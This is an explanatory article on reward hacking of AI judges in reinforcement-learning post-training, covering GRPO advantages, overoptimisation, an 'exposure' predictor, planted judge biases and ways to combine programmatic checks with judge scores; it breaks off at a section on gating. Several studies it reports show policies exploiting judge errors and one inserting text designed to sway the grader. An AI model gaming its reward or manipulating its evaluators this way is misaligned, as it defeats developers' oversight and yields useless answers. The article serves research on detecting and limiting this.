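# Using verifiable checks to limit the exploitation of AI judges in open-ended tasks

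## Judges, checks and tasks without a right answer

Language models learn most of what they can do by predicting text, and developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a procedure scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A program can score a sum or a sorting function by testing whether the result is right. Nobody has such a program for an essay, a piece of medical advice or a refusal to help with something dangerous, so developers usually have a second language model score those. The second model makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores can learn to produce whatever triggers them. A program can still check some properties of an open-ended answer, such as its length or whether a sentence it quotes appears in the document it cites. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied how much protection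 these partial checks give.

### How the training works

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and the number that training pushes it to raise the reward. Many experiments with judges use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for its reasoning model, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each answer gets a reward, and the method works out how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

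$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the group-normalised advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Most versions add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model.

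If four answers have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 0.3 to every reward would not change these advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of those differences, so rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give the same four advantages. A faint and perhaps arbitrary preference in the scoring can therefore push the policy as hard as a strong one. Some researchers, including Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, leave out the division by the standard deviation.

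With yes-or-no rewards, if all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If one answer gets 1 and the rest get 0, that answer has an advantage of +1.73; if three answers get 1, each has an advantage of +0.58. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, whether or not the answer deserved its reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this to explain why policies in its experiments exploited the scoring only on hard prompts.

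### Why an essay differs from a sum

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual way to score exact tasks. The policy puts the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI used only rules of this kind for reasoning tasks, having observed that policies exploit learned scoring models in large-scale training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that even in these fields the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality, since a correct final answer is weak evidence that the explanation above it makes sense.

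Exact checking works when someone can specify in advance a condition that separates good answers from bad ones and that a program can test. Essays can't be checked this way because good ones have so little in common. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, with many valid answers that each satisfy only part of a request. Refusals are also hard to check. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say a good refusal should explain the risk, decline the request, state the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. Each of these can be worded in many acceptable ways, and a search for "I can't help with that" would detect only the refusal itself. With advice, the right answer also depends on the asker's circumstances, which the prompt may not mention.

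One option is to replace the open-ended task with one that can be checked. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) treats the quality of creative writing or a summary as a hidden function that no program can compute, and trains on a game instead. The environment secretly makes one player the spy, so it can check the other players' accusations exactly. The resulting reward is accurate, but it measures how well players spot the spy, so rewarding an essay itself still requires something that can assess essays.

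### Judges

A judge is a trained model that scores or compares answers. One kind, the reward model, is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number and then trained on preferences, typically pairs of answers with one labelled "better". People or another model can supply the labels. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled to offset its bias towards one position, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Nobody can read the standards such models apply, because they are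 encoded in the models' weights.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the answer and instructions for grading. The instructions may only call for a score from 1 to 10, or they may also include a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that one prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that a rubric is written in natural language, so its ambiguities affect the reward.

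Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had strong models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. One of their rubrics concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. It asks whether the response applies the right dosing formula, whether it recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and whether it explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. In the explicit version of their method, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

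$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An "essential" criterion weighs 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. A "pitfall" criterion weighs 0.9 and is worded so that an answer meets it by avoiding the error. If a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones and one pitfall, an answer that misses only one important criterion earns 2.6 out of 3.3, or 0.79.

Training with rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms over training on a plain 1-to-10 score. The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. These results warrant some caution because HealthBench also grades by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

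A rubric narrows the question, but a judge still has to answer it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared candidate judges' verdicts on medical criteria with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the majority refused in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

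The form of the judge's verdict also matters. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with scores from 0 to 10. Ties within groups of answers became rarer in all eight settings, so training could use more of the differences between them. The resulting policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the judge's verdicts had not become consistently more accurate.

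### Two meanings of "verifier"

The literature uses the word "verifier" for both language models and programs. Mahmoud and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini a "training verifier" when it marks rubric criteria, and Lyu and colleagues describe language models that "act as the verifier" by comparing an answer with a reference. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the word for a program that enforces structural rules, and calls the language model beside it the judge. The difference matters for exploitation because a model's verdict can shift with tone or phrasing unrelated to the criterion, while a program such as a word counter applies the same rule to every answer.

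The useful distinction is between a check, which tests one property that a program, a lookup or an execution can settle, and a judge, which is any model that gives an opinion on quality, whatever its authors call it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed case for questions about images, where part of an answer is often exact. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the target. The extractor never receives the target, so it cannot copy it. The paper's rules also forbid asking the model whether the answer describes a scene correctly and then having a program confirm that the reply was "yes", because the result would still depend on a judge's opinion.

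### What can be checked in a 300-word answer

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and wants an answer of at most 300 words with sources. A good answer explains that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, suggests talking to a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen, and describes the signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

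A program can count the words and the citations. A lookup can confirm that the cited drug leaflet exists and contains the quoted sentence, and another can compare the claim about bleeding with a reference database. The judge assesses the rest: whether the answer opens with what the reader most needs, whether it omits something urgent, whether the warning is proportionate, and whether a worried person would understand the answer. Weng and colleagues divide the reward for open-ended prompts similarly. Programs test only explicit surface requirements, such as length, format and required strings. A judge marks rubric criteria, and a separate overall score covers how the parts fit together.

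The main kinds of partial check differ in what they take as input and in what they leave open.

| Check | What it examines | What it costs | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The output of code on chosen inputs | A safe place to run the code, and someone to write the tests | Other inputs, readability, any prose around the code |
| Format and length constraints | Word counts, headings, required or forbidden strings | Almost nothing | Truth, relevance, quality of writing |
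| Factual lookup | Single claims, compared with a database or retrieved passages | A search per claim, often with a model call to compare the texts | Claims that the source does not cover; whether the answer chose the claims that matter |
| Citation lookup | Whether the source exists and contains the quoted words | Fetching each source and comparing strings | Whether the passage supports the claim; claims without a citation |
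| Consistency tests | The judge's verdicts on the same answers, after a repeat call or a change of order | Extra judge calls | Errors that the judge makes every time |

The warfarin answer contains no code for unit tests to run, but constraints on form are easy to apply and take little computation. Before training, Jiang and colleagues had a language model use reference answers to write small Python tests and keyword lists. Running these during training took only 0.71% more computation than assigning random rewards.

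Checking claims by looking them up can still involve an AI judge. The medical fact-checker in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) retrieves passages and then prompts a language model to label each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or without evidence. The model must base its label on the passages alone, which is a much narrower task than grading the whole answer but still requires interpretation.

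Citations have the same problem. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) distinguishes sources that do not exist, real sources that the answer misrepresents, sources unrelated to the claim, and references too vague to trace. A database query detects an invented source, but detecting misrepresentation requires a person or model to compare the source with the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) therefore assesses separately whether a clinical answer reproduces a quotation correctly and whether the quotation is enough to support the claim. If the warfarin answer quoted a leaflet's storage instructions word for word beside its claim about bleeding, a string comparison would still pass it.

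Consistency tests evaluate the judge rather than the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same answer and criterion five times and measured how often its verdicts agreed. They also tried strict, neutral and lenient instructions to see which verdicts stayed the same. Disagreement shows that a verdict is unreliable, but agreement doesn't show that it is correct, since a judge that credits every mention of "consult your doctor" would give the same verdict every time.

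### Exploitation, and what a check might do about it

A policy exploits its reward when it raises its score through errors or gaps in the scoring, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Many papers call this reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for both attacks on a learned judge and neglect of unmeasured qualities. Exploitation requires no intent, only that answers with the flaw score above their group's average.

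In the warfarin case, the rubric might require the warning signs of bleeding, and the judge might accept "watch for unusual symptoms". Training would then favour the vague phrase, and the reader would never learn what to look for. A gap in the rubric does damage even when the judge makes no errors. If no criterion covers needless alarm, the policy loses no reward for listing more frightening complications.

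Researchers need a standard outside the reward to measure exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three stronger judges that never supplies the reward. At regular intervals during training, they calculate the importance-weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. They regard this share as a lower bound on exploitation, because a credit isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it. The panel is not ground truth, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The measure would miss errors that the judges share and qualities absent from the rubric.

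It is an open question whether checking some properties exactly makes a judge harder to exploit on the others, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Yu and colleagues prefer exact checks because they leave less room for exploitation. A hard limit of 300 words prevents a model from raising its score through sheer length, and requiring quotations to match their sources prevents it from doing so with invented quotations. If the judge's errors mostly depend on features like these, a few simple checks could remove much of the problem.

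Under the advantage formula, once all the answers in a group pass a check, that check no longer separates them, and the judge's scores alone determine which answers training reinforces. A policy that has learned to pass every check is then trained only on the judge's scores, including for tone, relevance and proportion, which no check covers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) finds that tests of explicit constraints can miss losses in response quality, and documents reward hacking in publicly released models. How far a check protects the rest of an answer therefore depends on which errors the judge makes, whether those errors correlate with something checkable, and how developers combine the check with the judge's score.

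## How training finds a judge's errors

A judge may be wrong about countless possible answers, but most of these errors do no harm because the policy never writes those answers. Exploitation begins when the policy happens to write an answer that the judge wrongly rewards, and then learns to write more like it. Researchers first measured how this affects overall quality, and have only recently begun to predict which errors a policy will find.

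### Rising scores and falling quality

The standard account comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to grade every trained policy would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then raised the scores that the small judges gave, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest.

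With both methods the small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They plotted the gold score against the distance the policy had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $y$ is an answer. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour answers that the starting policy rarely wrote. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

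$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both methods, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce it, but the values of these coefficients differ. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the small judge's score is the highest it has been. The team chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results with 60,000.

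With larger judges, $\beta$ was smaller and quality peaked at a higher level. More labelled comparisons also helped, although a judge needed about 2,000 before it did much better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have done.

Part of the problem is random error in the judge's scores, which makes some of the highest-scoring answers merely lucky. If the error is well behaved, the real improvement is smaller than the judge's scores suggest, but quality doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. A word limit would remove that particular error, and the hope is that other partial checks can do the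 same for other errors.

Better training data for the judge delays the fall, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the best achievable improvement in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more true improvement and risks overoptimisation. The experiments covered 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That is a 500-fold increase in labels, and it raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so they have yet to test the law on a policy in training.

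### How one error becomes a habit

These curves combine all of a judge's errors into one number, so they don't show how a single error spreads. Because the policy samples its answers at random, it occasionally writes a flawed one. The flaw spreads only if the judge accepts that answer and group normalisation turns the acceptance into a sizeable positive advantage. The policy then becomes slightly more likely to write the same kind of answer again. As it writes more of them, more earn rewards, and the flaw spreads faster.

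The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the policy will exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems, using a program to compare final answers and a judge to recheck those the program rejected. Fine-tuning the judge for this task raised the share of correct answers it recognised on a fixed test set from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. During training, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate original. The policy's best average score on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge and 57.3 with the original.

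Lyu and colleagues set out to explain results like this one. They combine the first two steps of the process in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers the policy writes at each training step, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that show a given flaw before training begins. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of these flawed answers that it accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of flawed answers rewarded per step at the start of training.

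Take an invented case in which a policy learns to give medical advice. Each step uses 32 prompts with 8 answers each, or 256 answers, and the judge marks every answer as acceptable or not. Three flaws turn up in the policy's early answers:

| Flaw | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague warning replaces the specific danger signs | 2% | 50% | 2.56 |
| The answer falsely says that a doctor has reviewed it | 0.2% | 95% | 0.49 |
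| The answer breaks off before the advice | 6% | 5% | 0.77 |

The vague warning has the highest exposure, because it appears about five times per step and earns a reward about half the time. If those rewards doubled its share to 4%, it would earn about five rewards per step and grow even faster. Someone testing only the judge would worry more about the false claim of a review, which the judge nearly always accepts, and someone reading only the policy's answers would notice the unfinished ones.

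### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each judge received the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. The researchers used a separate program, also with access to the correct answers, to detect exploitation but never to reward the policy. The policy model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the seven judges ranged from 0.5 billion to 35 billion.

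The study covered 14 kinds of flawed answer that had fooled judges in earlier work, including meaningless symbols, unsupported claims of correctness, instructions addressed to the grader and explanations that stop after the opening. The researchers measured false-positive rates by submitting an example of each kind to each judge on 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 of the policy's answers before training to measure how often it produced each kind.

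The researchers found only 19 such answers among 174,760 from the starting policy, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have produced an exposure below 0.03. They therefore added flawed answers to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each kind of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers rotated these percentages among the kinds from one starting policy to the next, so that a flaw's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

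They then ran 36 main experiments of 300 steps each. They counted a run as exploited when the share of answers that were wrong, accepted by the judge and of one particular kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the kind that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy had produced that kind. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequently produced in only 2. In 5 runs it was highest on neither measure, and only their product identified it.

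Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. At twice the exposure, it began in roughly half as many steps, as one would expect if a habit needs a certain number of rewards to form. Each exploited kind of error had produced between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. In the main runs, no kind with a starting exposure below 1.92 was exploited.

The researchers also compared the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with its original version, this time using the same starting policies for both. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted two kinds of flawed answer on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Another judge accepted each kind of flawed answer on at most 0.4% of problems,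 and no policy exploited it.

The added examples had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six experiments with only two flawed kinds, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one kind first, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other. In all six experiments, the policy first exploited the kind with the higher exposure.

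### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even for flaws with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no stricter on easy prompts, accepting 14.7% of the flawed answers on each set.

The difference comes from the group normalisation. When a judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer receives this advantage:

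$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 and 8 appear because the training software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size. If a flawed answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets 0.35. In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted flawed answer therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would still get about twice as much.

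Training can also suppress a flaw that sometimes earns rewards. If the judge accepts answers with the flaw less often than the policy's other answers, their average advantage is negative. Suppose that the judge of medical advice accepts 20% of all answers to hard questions and 60% of all answers to easier ones. If it accepts vague warnings 50% of the time on both, training makes them more common on hard questions and less common on easier ones. Unfinished answers, accepted 5% of the time, become less common on both. Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, and the adjusted score separated exploited from unexploited flaws even better, mainly because it no longer raised false alarms on easy prompts.

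The same arithmetic should apply to any judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on open-ended answers. The more honest attempts the judge rejects, the more strongly training reinforces each flawed answer it accepts. Adding a strict check could make this worse, because a flawed answer that passes both the check and the judge would have fewer other passing answers in its group.

### Blocking one error at a time

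An obvious response to a known error is to write a rule against it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard prompts, adding a program that rejected one kind of flawed answer regardless of the judge's verdict. They recorded their predictions before training began.

In two of the runs, the program blocked the kind of error that the judge accepted most often. The policy had not exploited that kind in the original runs, and it kept exploiting the one it had used before. A developer who tested only the judge would therefore have fixed its most frequent error and gained no protection.

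In the other two runs, the program blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different kind, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In one of these runs, the new kind was the one with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the policy exploited the kind with the third-highest exposure. The judge accepted the predicted kind on 30% of problems, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the predicted flaw offered almost no advantage and never spread. Across the four runs, exposure correctly predicted the exploited kind three times, while the false-positive rate never did.

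Something similar would happen in the medical example. With vague warnings blocked, unfinished answers would have the highest exposure, but the judge rejects nearly all of them. False claims of a doctor's review would spread instead, slowly at first because they are so rare.

In these experiments, no response of the blocked kind earned a reward, but the rule failed to protect the judge because the policy could exploit other errors almost as easily. A developer can measure exposure to decide which error to block first, but the measurement describes the starting policy and goes out of date as the policy changes. In three of the six runs with two kinds of flawed response, the second kind had replaced the first by the end of training, although its exposure was below 1.5 at the start. Once most responses in a group share one flaw, another flaw can earn an above-average reward only if the judge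 accepts it even more readily.

The researchers blocked only one kind at a time. Blocking every kind with a high exposure might work better, at least for a run of this length, but there is some reason to doubt it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of laws and regulations closed each loophole that a model found, and the model kept finding subtler ones.

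Four runs is a small sample, and the whole study used one small policy. Because the researchers planted the flaws, their results show which flaw spreads first once several are reasonably common, but not how often exploitation starts on its own. Larger policies may also find flaws outside the 14 kinds. The researchers could make these measurements because the mathematics problems had an answer key, which shows exactly which of the judge's acceptances are mistakes. For essays or advice, someone has to decide which answers are bad before anyone can calculate a false-positive rate.

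### Planting biases in a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies open-ended tasks without an answer key by giving a judge a known bias. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the feature is present. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when training starts to raise the bonus and lower the rubric score.

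Researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following tasks and health questions. For each task, they planted four biases in the reward, one per run. Each bias gave a bonus for one feature: certain words, a fixed three-part format, friendly closing phrases or self-praise. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had visibly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

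| Task | Bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health questions | Fixed format | Not observed | |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
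| Instruction following | Friendly closings | Not observed | |

The odds ratio shows whether good answers tended to have the feature early in training, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the feature in answers with a rubric score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the rest. A value near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both groups, and a value near 0.5 means it was more common in the lower-scoring answers. On each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. A friendly closing can appear at the end of a good answer and become more common as training reinforces that answer, while self-praise mostly appeared in answers with low rubric scores.

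The bonus was the same size for every bias, so differences in timing must come largely from the policy and the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not discover the two unexploited biases because it rarely wrote a friendly closing in an instruction-following task or a rigid format in a health answer. This fits the idea of exposure, in which a judge's error matters only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. It also means that a judge can go unexploited in one training run and still have an error that the policy would exploit in a longer one.

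Once the policy had found a bias, the rewarded feature spread more slowly if it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the policy directly for each feature, it produced the words every time, friendly closings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the format, which spread most slowly, only 66% of the time. Larger bonuses made exploitation start earlier. For certain words in health answers, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

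The damage went beyond the planted feature. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bias towards self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained policy and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, sometimes showed little or no decline. The researchers suspect this is because the comparing model shared some of the planted preferences.

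Wang and colleagues used simple text-matching rules to find the planted features and date the start of exploitation. A program can therefore detect several of these habits with little computation, if someone already knows what to look for. In ordinary training, nobody plants the bias, and a judge may have many at once. The evidence on timing also comes from six exploited biases and mainly one policy.

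### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are harder to exploit. The study followed the design of the 2022 experiments. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores, some directly and others after reasoning.

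Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended up severely exploiting it. The training judge gave most of these policies scores close to 9, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Enlarging the training judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed the collapse. Neither a penalty on KL divergence nor giving the training judge rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

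Policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters looked far better. Their gold scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose steeply. The researchers read the answers of one such policy and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge too. Its answers did not do what the user had asked and contained text designed to influence the grading. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this, without success.

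The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Two other policies, built on different starting models, did not reach comparable scores, so the result depends partly on what the starting model tends to write.

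The usual test of a judge, its agreement with the gold judge, did not show which judges the policies would exploit. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, and a version that had learned only from the final scores scored 85.1. Policies trained with the first judge earned high gold scores, while those trained with the second showed the familiar collapse. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had the highest agreement score of the three, 87.8, and policies exploited it as well.

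Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate a judge, which the models of the time were too weak to do. In these later experiments, the training score and the gold score rose together while the answers became useless. The panel of three stronger judges that Mahmoud and colleagues use to measure exploitation could fail in the same way, although one trick is less likely to work on all three.

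## Ways to combine a check with a judge's score

Leaving the judge out of the reward would stop a policy from exploiting it, but the policy would then learn little about writing good answers, because a reward for the final answer gives it no incentive to improve anything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares policies rewarded for correct final answers with policies rewarded by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the policies rewarded for correctness scored 29.9 after training on mathematics problems and 35.1 after training on questions from many fields. Another policy rewarded for correctness, trained on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3. The policies rewarded by a reward model scored 47.8 after training on the questions from many fields and 61.2 after training on ordinary chat requests. Some of this gain may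 reflect preferences that the reward model shares with the benchmark's judge.

Developers therefore keep the judge and combine its score with one or more checks. Take the warfarin question again, and suppose that the only check is whether the answer's quotation appears in the leaflet it cites. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Content | Check | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short and useful, with a genuine quotation | Passes | 0.40 |
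| B | Padded with general reassurance, with a genuine quotation | Passes | 0.90 |
| C | Fluent and confident, with an invented quotation | Fails | 0.95 |
| D | Confused, with an invented quotation | Fails | 0.30 |

A is the best answer, but this judge gives padded answers higher scores and doesn't detect invented quotations. If the reward were the judge's score alone, C would have the highest advantage, at +1.08, and A would have −0.82.

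### Adding the scores together

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$r = w\,c + (1 - w)\,s$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, $s$ is the judge's score, and $w$ is the weight of the check. Answers that fail the check still get a graded reward, so the model can learn from them too.

With weights of 0.3 for the check and 0.7 for the judge, the combined scores are 0.93 for B, 0.665 for C, 0.58 for A and 0.21 for D. C loses 0.3 for its invented quotation, but its higher judge's score still puts it ahead of A. C's advantage is +0.27 and A's is −0.06, so training makes invented quotations more likely and short, useful answers slightly less likely.

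A larger weight on the check would correct the order of A and C. A scores higher than C once $w$ exceeds about 0.35, and above 0.5 no failing answer can beat a passing one, because the judge's scores only run from 0 to 1. But a weight that high also reduces the judge's influence on prompts where its score is useful, and B still ranks first at every weight below 1.

Weng and colleagues use a sum of this kind for writing, instruction following and decision support:

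$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + a\,s_g}{2 + a}$$

The rubric score $s_r$ and the overall score $s_g$ come from a judge, $s_c$ is the share of checks the answer passes, and $a$ sets the weight of the overall score. If $a$ is 1, the checks make up a third of the reward, so failing one of three checks lowers the reward by only 0.11. The researchers gradually reduced $a$ over about 800 training steps. Four policies' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. A weighted sum can evidently produce good results, although language models grade three of those benchmarks and may share the training judge's preferences.

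The scales of the two scores matter as much as the weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. Its judge's ratings run from 5 to 25, and its checking programs give either 0 or 25. The paper describes these programs as an objective anchor against reward hacking, but only some training examples have one. Another program extracts the prediction before the judge reads it, so the model can't raise its score by praising itself in its reasoning.

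*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found that weights don't reliably set priorities, even when the rewards are on a common scale. If one goal is much easier than another, the policy often pursues the easy one regardless of the weights. Group normalisation also discards information about the total reward. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer meets one goal in the first case and both in the second.

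One method normalises each reward separately within a group of responses and then adds the results. In tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, where programs computed the rewards, it did better than the usual method of normalising the sum. It raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3%.

For the four warfarin answers, however, separate normalisation makes the problem worse. The judge's scores vary less than the pass-or-fail results, so dividing each by its own spread increases the judge's influence on the total. Before any further rescaling, C's advantage rises from +0.27 to +0.45 and A's falls from −0.06 to −0.27. The weights now have the effect the developer specified, but giving this judge a weight of 0.7 was a mistake.

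### Letting the judge's score count only after a pass

A gate removes the possibility of compensating for a failed check:

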